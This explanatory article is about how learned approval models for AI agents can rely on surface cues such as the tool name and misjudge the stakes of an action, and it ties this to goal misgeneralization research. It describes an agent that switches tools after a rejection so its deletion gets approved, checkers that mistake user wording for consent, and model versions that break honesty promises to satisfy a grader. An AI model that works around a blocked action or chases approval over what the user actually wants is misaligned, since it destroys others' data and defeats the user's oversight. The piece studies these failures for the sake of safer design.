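# Spurious features in learned models of what a user would approve

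## What an approval model is and what it can get wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools to open files, run commands, send messages or make purchases. Most agents ask the user for permission before some of these actions. Users who face dozens of requests a day want fewer, so developers have built software that answers for them. An approval model is any rule or learned model that predicts whether a user would approve an action, and so determines whether the agent must ask. Many approval models use approval records, each of which is a logged request with the user's answer, approve or reject.

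A user approves a particular action in particular circumstances, but the model has to extend that answer to other actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions. Two of them update their policies from the user's choices and give the user no way to reverse the update. Michael and Roesner object that such designs assume one decision holds for all future circumstances.

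### An office assistant with two tools

For example, an assistant might organize one employee's files. It has a file tool, which can read, move, overwrite and delete files, and a command shell, which can run any text command. Both tools reach the same folders, and deleting a file has the same effect with either one. The employee's own drafts are in a test environment, a practice copy of the office's filing system that the IT department restores every night. Colleagues' client contracts are on a shared drive with no backup.

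Suppose the assistant asked for permission 100 times in its first month. Seventy requests were to change the employee's drafts in the test environment using the file tool, and the employee approved them all. The other thirty were to delete or overwrite contracts on the shared drive using the shell, and the employee rejected them all. The assistant must now decide which actions to take without asking.

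### Four kinds of approval model

The simplest approval model is a saved allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets matching actions through. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, which starts a project's tests. The prompt includes an option to approve and not ask again for `npm test *`. If the user picks it, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in that project. The asterisk matches any text, so one approval covers every command that begins with `npm test`.

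Commands that begin alike can do very different things. Devbox is a program that runs other commands inside a prepared environment, so a rule for `devbox run *` also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete the current folder and its contents. Text matching can also be too narrow. A rule that allows downloads from GitHub's `http` address does not match the `https` address, and Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile". Programmers have added safeguards to Claude Code for known cases. For example, a saved rule for the search command `find` does not cover a `find` command that deletes what it finds. But the rules still work by matching text.

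Broad rules are common. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for the shell by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run arbitrary code and so permit any command in practice. Anthropic does not specify the base of the last two figures. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that permits everything. If they are shares of the rule-writers, the proportion is about 24% of active users (48% of 49.5%). Either way, many people approve commands by the name of the program rather than by what the commands could do. These are programmers who chose their own rules, so the figures don't give an error rate for a model that learns from approvals. In the office, a saved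 rule that allows the file tool would cover both the drafts and the contracts.

**A language model with the user's past answers.** The developer puts some of the user's earlier requests and answers in a language model's prompt, along with the new request, and the model predicts the next answer. The model's weights don't change, so it generalizes from a handful of examples and whatever it learned about files, money and privacy in its original training. That knowledge can help, since the model may already have learned that client contracts matter more than drafts. But the method doesn't ensure that the model uses this knowledge rather than the tool name, which separates the examples neatly.

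**A classifier can learn from many users' answers.** A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here approve and reject, using the features that went with each answer across all the users. Such classifiers predate language-model agents. LERSSE's *Predicting Smartphone Users' Permission Decisions*, an announcement from a computer-security laboratory at the University of British Columbia, describes a 2017 classifier for phone apps' permission requests. It predicted users' decisions correctly 96.8% of the time and made a quarter as many errors as the systems then in use. Pooling users' answers helps when a new user has few records, but the predictions for that user then depend on other people's habits. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines a prompted language model with recommendations drawn from users who answered similarly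 in a survey.

A classifier can also learn from one person, and the closest published relative of the office assistant's problem works this way. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, present a prototype coding agent that describes each proposed action by 13 numbers. They include the size of the change, how much of the code it affects, the counts of earlier approvals and denials, and the agent's stated confidence. The classifier is a logistic regression, which computes a score

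p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃)),

where each x is one of the numbers, each w is the weight on it, and b is a constant. The weights start at values that the engineers chose, and the program adjusts them after every decision the developer makes. In the demonstration, an action with a score above 0.90 goes ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead with a note for later inspection, and one below 0.20 makes the agent ask. Five approvals on one utility file lower the bar for that file in later sessions. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet use reversibility as a sign of risk. They tested it on synthetic decisions only, so their results establish that the mechanism works and leave open how it would treat a real person's history.

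A **permission checker** is a language model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in the user's place. It generalizes from a written policy, and developers usually do not train it on that user's own records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail. Its prompt is a fixed template with three slots that users can edit: which systems to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the checker into a bad decision. Under the template, the checker must judge an action by its real-world impact and not only by the text of the command. Auto mode also suspends the broad interpreter rules above, because they would let commands bypass the checker. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar checker, a separate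 agent that weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. As OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains, that agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization.

Instructing a model to look at impact does not remove the problem. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its checker had let through and found that in most of them the checker had identified the danger but was wrong about what counted as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. Anthropic calls such material "approval-shaped evidence". The finding only partly applies to a model that learns from one user's approvals, because the checker's mistake did not come from approval records. But it does show that a language model can detect the danger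 and still act on something that merely resembles permission.

### Stakes, surface cues and conflict cases

The stakes of an action are the harm it could do. They depend on whether the user can undo it, how much it affects, whose property or data it touches, and who outside sees the result. In the office, deleting a draft from the test environment would lose at most a day's work on the user's own file, while deleting a contract from the shared drive would permanently destroy a colleague's document.

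People can label much of this consistently. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three annotators label 120 agent tools by action type, data sensitivity, and whether the effects reach beyond the user's own environment. Their agreement was 0.88 or 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect. But these labels describe what a tool can do, and a shell can do nearly anything, so the office assistant needs a judgment about each request.

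Users also consider more than the stakes of an action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Permission decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, but also on whether it fitted the task, how familiar the person was with the agent, and where the agent was running. A user may well reject a harmless action because it is unrelated to the task.

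A surface cue is a property of how a request looks or arrives that does not itself change the stakes. It can be the request's wording, the time of day or the name of the tool. In the office, the tool name is a surface cue because both tools can do the same things to the same files. Elsewhere, a name can indicate different stakes. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses Wu and colleagues' survey data, notes that people approve sharing a type of data, such as their location, with one app but not with another. The app's name identifies who receives the data, and the recipient is part of the stakes.

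A surface cue does harm when it becomes a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the approval records but is not a reason for it, so the prediction fails when circumstances change. Suppose one rule for the office assistant approves whatever uses the file tool, and another approves changes to the user's own recoverable files. Both rules give the right answer on all 100 records, so accuracy on those records gives no reason to prefer either. The tool name is spurious if the employee rejected the thirty shell requests because they threatened the contracts. But the records would be identical if the employee could not read shell commands and refused them all on principle. In that case the tool name would be a real reason, and a model that used it would predict this user correctly.

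Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig's classifier on 15 synthetic decisions for each of three invented developers: one cautious, one permissive, and one who approved tests and documentation but rejected large changes. In all three cases, the weight on the agent's stated confidence moved towards approval, by 0.27, 0.81 and 0.49 respectively. The developers' descriptions mention the kind, size and security of changes, but never the agent's confidence, which doesn't make a change such as a deletion any easier to undo. With so few decisions, all of them artificial, this example illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how often it occurs with real users.

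The two office rules give different answers only on a conflict case, a request where the surface cue points to one answer and the stakes point to another.

| Request | Answer by tool name | Answer by stakes | Conflict case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool deletes a draft in the test environment | Approve | Approve | No |
| Shell deletes a contract on the shared drive | Reject | Reject | No |
| File tool deletes a contract on the shared drive | Approve | Reject | Yes |
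| Shell deletes a draft in the test environment | Reject | Approve | Yes |

The 100 records contain only requests like those in the first two rows. An error on the third row would lose a colleague's contract, while an error on the last would only make the employee answer an unnecessary question.

### The coin experiment

The standard demonstration of this kind of failure uses a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, against a wall.

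The researchers then placed the coin at random spots. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward during training as collecting the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

This pattern is called goal misgeneralization. The system is trained on correct feedback and stays competent in new situations, but it pursues something other than what was intended. The correct feedback separates it from goal misspecification, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as a training objective that fails to capture what people want. The coin agent's feedback was correct because the agent received its reward if and only if it reached the coin.

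Overall success rates can hide the failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the displaced coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent. It may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. An approval model could likewise score well on a mixed batch of requests because most of them are not conflict cases.

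*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition of goal misgeneralization to any learning system, so it also covers approval models, which play no game and earn no points. One of the paper's examples is close to a language model with a user's past answers in its prompt. The researchers showed a language model ten worked dialogues, and in all ten it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns before computing a sum. When the model was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

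For the office assistant, the file tool corresponds to the right-hand end of the level, and low stakes to the coin. The experiment shows that a model can learn the wrong lesson even from correct feedback, but it doesn't measure how often an approval model would. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. But their game generates new levels automatically, whereas 2% of the employee's records would be only two requests.

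## When reliance on surface cues counts as goal misgeneralization

An approval model that decides by tool name makes mistakes, but only some of them count as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define the term in enough detail to apply it to the office assistant.

### Testing the office assistant

Besides correct feedback and lasting competence, the definition requires that the model perform some non-trivial task other than the intended one almost perfectly in the new situation. Developers must also be able to get the model to do the intended task with a little tuning, such as a new prompt or a small amount of extra training. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

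Suppose an assistant learns from an employee's 100 answers about which actions to approve, and its approval model comes to approve any action that uses the file tool. This is goal misgeneralization if the employee was judging the stakes of each action, because the feedback was correct but the model learned a different rule from it. If the employee was instead refusing every use of the shell, the model has not misgeneralized.

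Whether the model has the necessary ability depends on its inputs. If each request lists the folder and its backup status, a few corrected examples might teach the model to base its decisions on them. If the model receives only the tool name and the time, no amount of tuning will make it protect the contracts. Hedwig's classifier has this problem with reversibility.

The unintended target shows up only on conflict cases. A test might use 20 of them, ten in which the file tool deletes a contract and ten in which the shell deletes a draft. A model that decides by tool name would match the tool name 20 times and the stakes 0 times. A model that guesses because it cannot interpret unfamiliar requests would match each about 10 times. A tester therefore needs to score the model against both the stakes and the tool name. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar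 check on game-playing agents. The researchers scored the agents on the unintended goal, which had never been used for training, and the results suggested that the agents were still skilled enough to pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues add two prerequisites. A proxy, such as the tool name, must correlate with the intended goal during training and diverge from it later. Training must also be varied enough to produce robust abilities. A hundred records about two folders are hardly varied enough, so a small classifier trained only on them might simply fail on an unfamiliar request. A language model already has abilities from its original training, so it is the more likely candidate for goal misgeneralization.

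The published example closest to the office assistant is a toy one from Shah and colleagues, in which an assistant learns to book flights from a user's past bookings. It scores each flight using weights for each unit of price, each stop, and flying at night. The user, Alice, dislikes all three, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, as if she enjoyed paying more and flying at night. One of her two past bookings works out as follows.

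| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, price 7 (her choice) | −7 − 3 = −10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| One stop, night, price 4 | −4 − 5 − 3 = −12 | 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 |
| One stop, day, price 8 | −8 − 5 = −13 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

The right weights and the ones the assistant uses both rank her choice first, and they also agree on her other booking. On a new list of flights, the assistant books the one she would like least, even though her bookings were correct feedback and it could have used the right weights.

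Such ambiguity makes goal misgeneralization possible but not certain. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training an agent in an environment ambiguous between goals may cause goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues likewise call their prerequisites for it necessary but not sufficient. Whether it occurs also depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others.

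### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the assistant deletes a contract with the file tool and nothing stops it. The cause may be bad feedback. Perhaps a few such requests did come up in the first month, and the employee approved them in a hurry. The approval model then accurately predicts the employee's mistaken answers. This is a form of goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

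Alternatively, the employee answered correctly and the approval model learned to rely on the tool name, so its standard for approval is wrong. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for this error in learned reward functions. The true reward depends on one feature, but the learner concludes that a second feature affects the reward because the two are highly correlated in the training data.

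The approval model may also be right and the agent wrong. A developer might use the model's outputs to train a new version of the assistant, rewarding approved actions and penalizing rejected ones. If only the shell touches contracts during training, the assistant may learn to avoid the shell. The developer, impressed by its record, then lets it act without asking, and it deletes a contract with the file tool. The approval model would have rejected that action if it had been consulted.

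| Failure | User's answers | Approval model | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad feedback | Wrong | Predicts the answers faithfully | The approval records |
| Misidentified standard | Right | Decides by tool name | The approval model |
| Goal misgeneralization in the strict sense | Right | Right | The agent's training |

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a misidentified standard from strict goal misgeneralization, in which the agent goes wrong even though the correct reward is present throughout training. Tien, He and colleagues trained simulated robots on learned rewards and found that the learned reward itself was wrong. To confirm this, they used it to score both the robot's poor behaviour and the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. The poor behaviour scored higher, so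 the robot's training had worked and the fault lay in the reward.

The same check works in the office. A tester can submit the contract deletion to the approval model. If the model rejects it, the problem is in the agent, but if the model approves it, the tester still has to rule out bad feedback. Langosco and colleagues note that behaviour caused by a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while goal misgeneralization scores poorly. The tester can therefore show the employee the same request in an ordinary permission prompt. If the employee approves it, that would suggest the model reproduced its feedback, whereas a rejection would suggest it learned the wrong standard.

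An approval model that misidentifies the standard despite correct feedback also shows goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it, because the model is itself a learning system. Tien and colleagues use the term only for the agent. The wider usage suits approval models better, since most of them screen an agent's requests and are never used to train one. But anyone who adopts it should say which system has misgeneralized.

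*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that these failures can also occur together, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of their coin-game agent relied on different cues: the critic, which estimates how good a situation is, and the actor, which uses those estimates to learn which moves to make. The critic gave high scores to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest to spots beside the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Correcting an approval model may therefore not correct an agent that has already trained on it.

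It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a failure was goal misgeneralization or the result of feedback that rewarded the wrong behaviour. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, once answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculated that its training had included few harmful questions, so an informative answer had almost always been the right one. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and they may have preferred answers like this one. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was unclear. For an approval model, the equivalent evidence is the user's answers to similar requests, which is a reason to keep those answers.

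### Does a classifier have a goal?

A classifier makes no plans, so it may seem wrong to say that it pursues anything. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in separating a model's capabilities from its goal in supervised learning, where training uses labelled examples. They can make this separation in reinforcement learning, where an agent's capabilities are roughly its understanding of how the environment works and its goal corresponds to a reward function.

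Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour fit a goal, so the model need not want the goal or represent it internally. They suggest that reliance on spurious cues in image classification can count as goal misgeneralization, and give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Its "goal" would be to detect rulers. This usage is consistent, but almost any systematic error can be described as pursuing a goal, so the word "goal" adds little to "spurious feature".

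The approval model has no aim of its own, but the agent acting on its verdicts does. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to free up disk space. The approval model rejects a shell command that would delete old contracts, so the assistant tries to delete them with the file tool instead, and the model approves. Together, the two programs have competently done something the employee never allowed.

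An agent that keeps trying also makes the approval model's errors more harmful. If the model wrongly approves 5% of forbidden requests, one attempt has a 5% chance of approval. With ten variants and independent errors, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the model relies on a cue such as the tool name, the errors are not independent, and an agent that switches tools once gets every deletion approved.

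The label also affects what a developer should fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a reward model. If the reward model is biased, improving the agent's model of the environment can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, a more capable office assistant would discover the file-tool route sooner. More records of the same two kinds wouldn't help either, since both rules would fit them all. The developer has to find the component that decides by tool name and give it examples in which the tool name and the stakes call for different decisions.

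### Salience and earlier training

Inductive biases determine which of two confounded features a system follows. Brown and Young (2026) measured these biases systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, training agents to reach an object in a small maze. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross, so the reward never showed whether colour or shape mattered. Some agents trained on only one object, while others went on to train on a second. Further agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor object, bringing the total to 298. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs.

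The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, but the balance depended on the features. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

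An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage of training. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the second object's new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple mathematical model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until their sum reaches a fixed target. More salient features get a larger share of each increase. Suppose all features are equally salient and start at 0, and the target is 2.

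| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent has learned to value red. The two features split the remaining 1, so the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training.

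With fitted saliences, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut comparisons. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%, and one that ignored the order of the stages was correct in 87.1%. Accounting for what an agent had learned earlier therefore improved predictions substantially, but accounting for the order added little on average.

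An approval model could behave similarly. If the file tool already predicts approval after the first month, the model will learn little about ownership from later approvals of file-tool changes to the employee's own drafts. A logistic regression that updates after each decision in the usual way does this because each adjustment is proportional to the gap between the predicted and actual answer. Refitting the model from scratch on all the records would remove the effect of order but not the confounding.

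This is an analogy, since Brown and Young studied one type of neural network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence. Results differ even between mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. No general ranking of features is likely to predict whether an approval model will follow the tool name or the folder, so developers will have to test their own models.

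### Confounded goals in language models

Language models do not always rely on the easier cue. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and some larger models still solved the problems (*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*).

It can also be unclear whether an agent has learned to do what its user wants or whatever its grader rewards, because the two goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these goals in OpenAI's o3 model. They took versions from different points in a training run that included no safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards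 finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse.

In one test, the model had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behavior depended far more on what it had learned about the grader.

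These models trained on many automated graders, not on one person's approvals, so the percentages do not carry over to an office assistant. But training an agent on an approval model's verdicts leaves the same ambiguity about whether it learns to serve the user or to get approval. More varied examples can separate the tool name from the stakes, so that a model that follows the tool name gets some of them wrong. As Højmark and colleagues point out, this remedy may fail against an agent that seeks approval. If the agent correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it scores well on every new example too, so training does not penalize it for seeking approval.

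## Why approval records make surface cues look reliable

An approval model can learn to rely on the stakes of an action rather than the tool name only if its records include cases where the two point to different decisions. Ordinary use produces few such cases, because the office assistant gets similar jobs every week and usually does each one with the same tool.

Suppose the assistant keeps asking for permission until there are 200 approval records. The high-stakes requests are to delete or overwrite colleagues' contracts, and the low-stakes ones are to change the employee's own drafts.

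| Request | Records | Employee's answer | Answer by tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, file tool | 150 | Approve | Approve |
| High stakes, shell | 46 | Reject | Reject |
| High stakes, file tool | 2 | Reject | Approve |
| Low stakes, shell | 2 | Approve | Reject |

A rule that uses only the tool name classifies 196 of the 200 actions correctly, or 98%. It approves 2 of the 48 actions it should block, a miss rate of about 4%, and blocks 2 of the 152 acceptable actions, a false-block rate of about 1%.

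Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which they keep out of its training. If they collect 50 more records under the same conditions, each has a 2% chance of being a conflict case. The test then has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no conflict cases, in which case the tool-name rule gets a perfect score. It has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no contract deletions through the file tool, the harmful kind of conflict case. Setting aside 50 of the existing 200 records instead only lowers the chance of getting no conflict cases to 31%, and any conflict cases in the test are no longer available for training.

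Suppose an update lets the file tool handle large shared folders, and the assistant starts using it for half of its high-stakes actions. The tool-name rule approves all of those, so its miss rate rises from about 4% to 50%. But only 48 of every 200 requests are high-stakes. The rule makes 24 errors on contracts and 2 on drafts, so its overall accuracy falls only to 87%.

### Wrong answers and uncertain stakes

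Real reviewers make mistakes. If a random 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, a rule that follows the stakes perfectly matches only 90% of them. The tool-name rule matches an answer when it agrees with the stakes and the answer is right, or when it disagrees with the stakes and the answer is wrong:

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884, or 88.4%.

In a test of 50 records, the gap of 1.6 percentage points is less than one record, so the tool-name rule has about a 44% chance of scoring at least as well as the correct rule.

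This calculation assumes that the model can read the stakes perfectly. Suppose it instead estimates them from the folder path and is right 90% of the time, whichever tool the request uses. Among the file-tool requests, it will on average judge 15 of the 150 draft changes and 1.8 of the two contract deletions to be high-stakes. About 89% of the file-tool requests it judges high-stakes are therefore harmless draft changes, so the most accurate prediction is that the user would approve them. Among the shell requests it judges low-stakes, an average of 4.6 involve contracts and 1.8 involve drafts, so the most accurate prediction is that the user would reject them.

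The tool-name rule is therefore the most accurate model, and more records in the same proportions would not change that. Rejecting a file-tool request would improve accuracy only if the model judged the stakes correctly more than 98.7% of the time. But accuracy treats a lost contract and an unnecessary question as equally bad. If the developer counted a lost contract as ten times worse, the model should ask about the dangerous-looking file-tool requests, since 1.8 × 10 is more than 15.

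### What the formulas can and cannot separate

Much of the research on this problem uses comparisons instead of approvals. A person sees two options and picks the better one, and a program learns a reward, a numerical score r for each option. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that the person prefers option B to option A:

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

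Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. An approval is the special case in which the other option is to do nothing, with a score of 0:

P(approve x) = 1 / (1 + e^−r(x)).

If r is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression, the method in the Hedwig coding agent.

For the office, let s be 1 for a low-stakes request and 0 for a high-stakes one, and let t be 1 for the file tool and 0 for the shell. The score is r = b + w₁s + w₂t, where b is a constant. In the first month's 100 records, s and t were always equal, so r = b + (w₁ + w₂)s. Those records can determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately. The table below shows the probability of approval when b = −2 and w₁ + w₂ = 4.

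| Weight on stakes | Weight on tool | Draft, file tool | Contract, shell | Contract, file tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

All three models fit the records equally well. Comparisons have the same limitation, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, w₁(s_B − s_A) + w₂(t_B − t_A), and the two brackets are equal when s and t always match. A neural network has it too, because any function of the stakes gives the same values on these records as some function of the tool name.

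*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that to predict how people would judge new combinations of features, a learner needs data in which every combination can occur. If two features are perfectly correlated, the learner cannot separate their effects. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also points out that far more rules fit any finite sample than are correct.

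Chance, rather than the data, can then determine which rule the model learns. Chen and colleagues built small grid-world tasks with misleading features. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Since good agents stop at the goal, still water predicts success. The researchers trained on each task five times with different random seeds, and standard preference learning rewarded the misleading feature in some runs but not others. In one task, the agent's average return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. An approval model could vary in the same way, so retraining it on identical records could change whether the assistant may delete a contract.

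### Why the easier cue often wins

The 200 records include four conflict cases, which provide some evidence against relying on the tool name. But a learner may still use it because it is easier to extract than the stakes. The tool name is a single word in a fixed field, whereas the stakes depend on the folder, its owner and its backup schedule.

In logistic regression, for example, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input. If the stakes and the tool name always match and both inputs are 0 or 1, their weights grow equally. If the stakes input is only half as large, its weight grows half as fast, and its contribution to the score (the weight times the input) is a quarter of the tool name's. The tool name then makes up four-fifths of their combined contribution. With the figures in the last table, the model would give a contract deletion through the file tool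 a 77% probability of approval.

Neural networks can rely on a cue that is easier to extract even when it predicts the answer less well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the answer, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. In one experiment, the intended feature predicted the answer 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times stronger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models had little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to create it. The two features differed in predictivity by five percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the two office rules, although the datasets were synthetic and had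 3,200 training examples each.

Linear models have a different weakness when many inputs are irrelevant. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input matched the correct answer every time. Another, the shortcut, matched it 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, when the researchers reversed the shortcut's relationship to the answer.

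Puli and colleagues traced this to the training method's tendency to favor small weights. The shortcut was a large input and needed only a small weight, so the model used it for most examples and memorized the conflict cases by their noise. An approval model could do the same with four conflict cases. Even if it classified every training record correctly, it might have learned that the employee rejected two particular file names at 4:52 and 5:10 p.m., and nothing about contracts.

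A language model with the user's past answers in its prompt may favour the meaningful feature over the surface cue. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0. They then tested the models on cases where the features conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models generally labelled reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length or punctuation. When comparing two texts, the basic model tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, but the version trained with human feedback relied on meaning.

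These models are much older than the ones in current agents, and they classified text, not permissions. If the pattern holds, a prompted approval model might protect the contracts without having seen a conflict case, but it would also have trouble with an employee who really does refuse every shell command on principle. When Si and colleagues wanted the labels to depend on punctuation, the version trained with human feedback kept following sentiment despite instructions and clarifying examples.

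### The robot experiments

Tien and colleagues (2022) gave the most detailed early demonstration that a model can have high test accuracy despite having learned the wrong standard. Their simulated robots had three main tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers took a robot that already performed well and replaced some share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This produced 324 recorded attempts of varying quality, which made 52,326 pairs to compare. A program used the task's true reward to label the better attempt in each pair, so the feedback contained no errors.

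The researchers fitted a neural network to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts. They then trained one new robot to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
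| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and even behind the head. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon had approached from the front, where the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's predicts success as well as the distance does. Beyond the mouth, the distance grows again, but the signed difference keeps changing in the direction that the learned reward favoured. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

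In the reaching data, faster rotation was slightly correlated with a higher true reward, so the network learned to reward speed slightly. This hardly affected its test results, because the test attempts came from the same source as the training attempts. Training a new robot on the learned reward exposed the error, because the robot could spin much faster than anything in the data and earn far more reward for it. The robot scored 45.0 on the learned reward and −42.7 on the true reward, compared with 3.4 and −5.6 for a robot trained on the true reward. Penalizing the new robot for straying from the original data made its performance even worse.

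An agent that keeps retrying blocked requests also tends to find an approval model's errors, even if the model only screens requests and no robot trains against it for a million steps.

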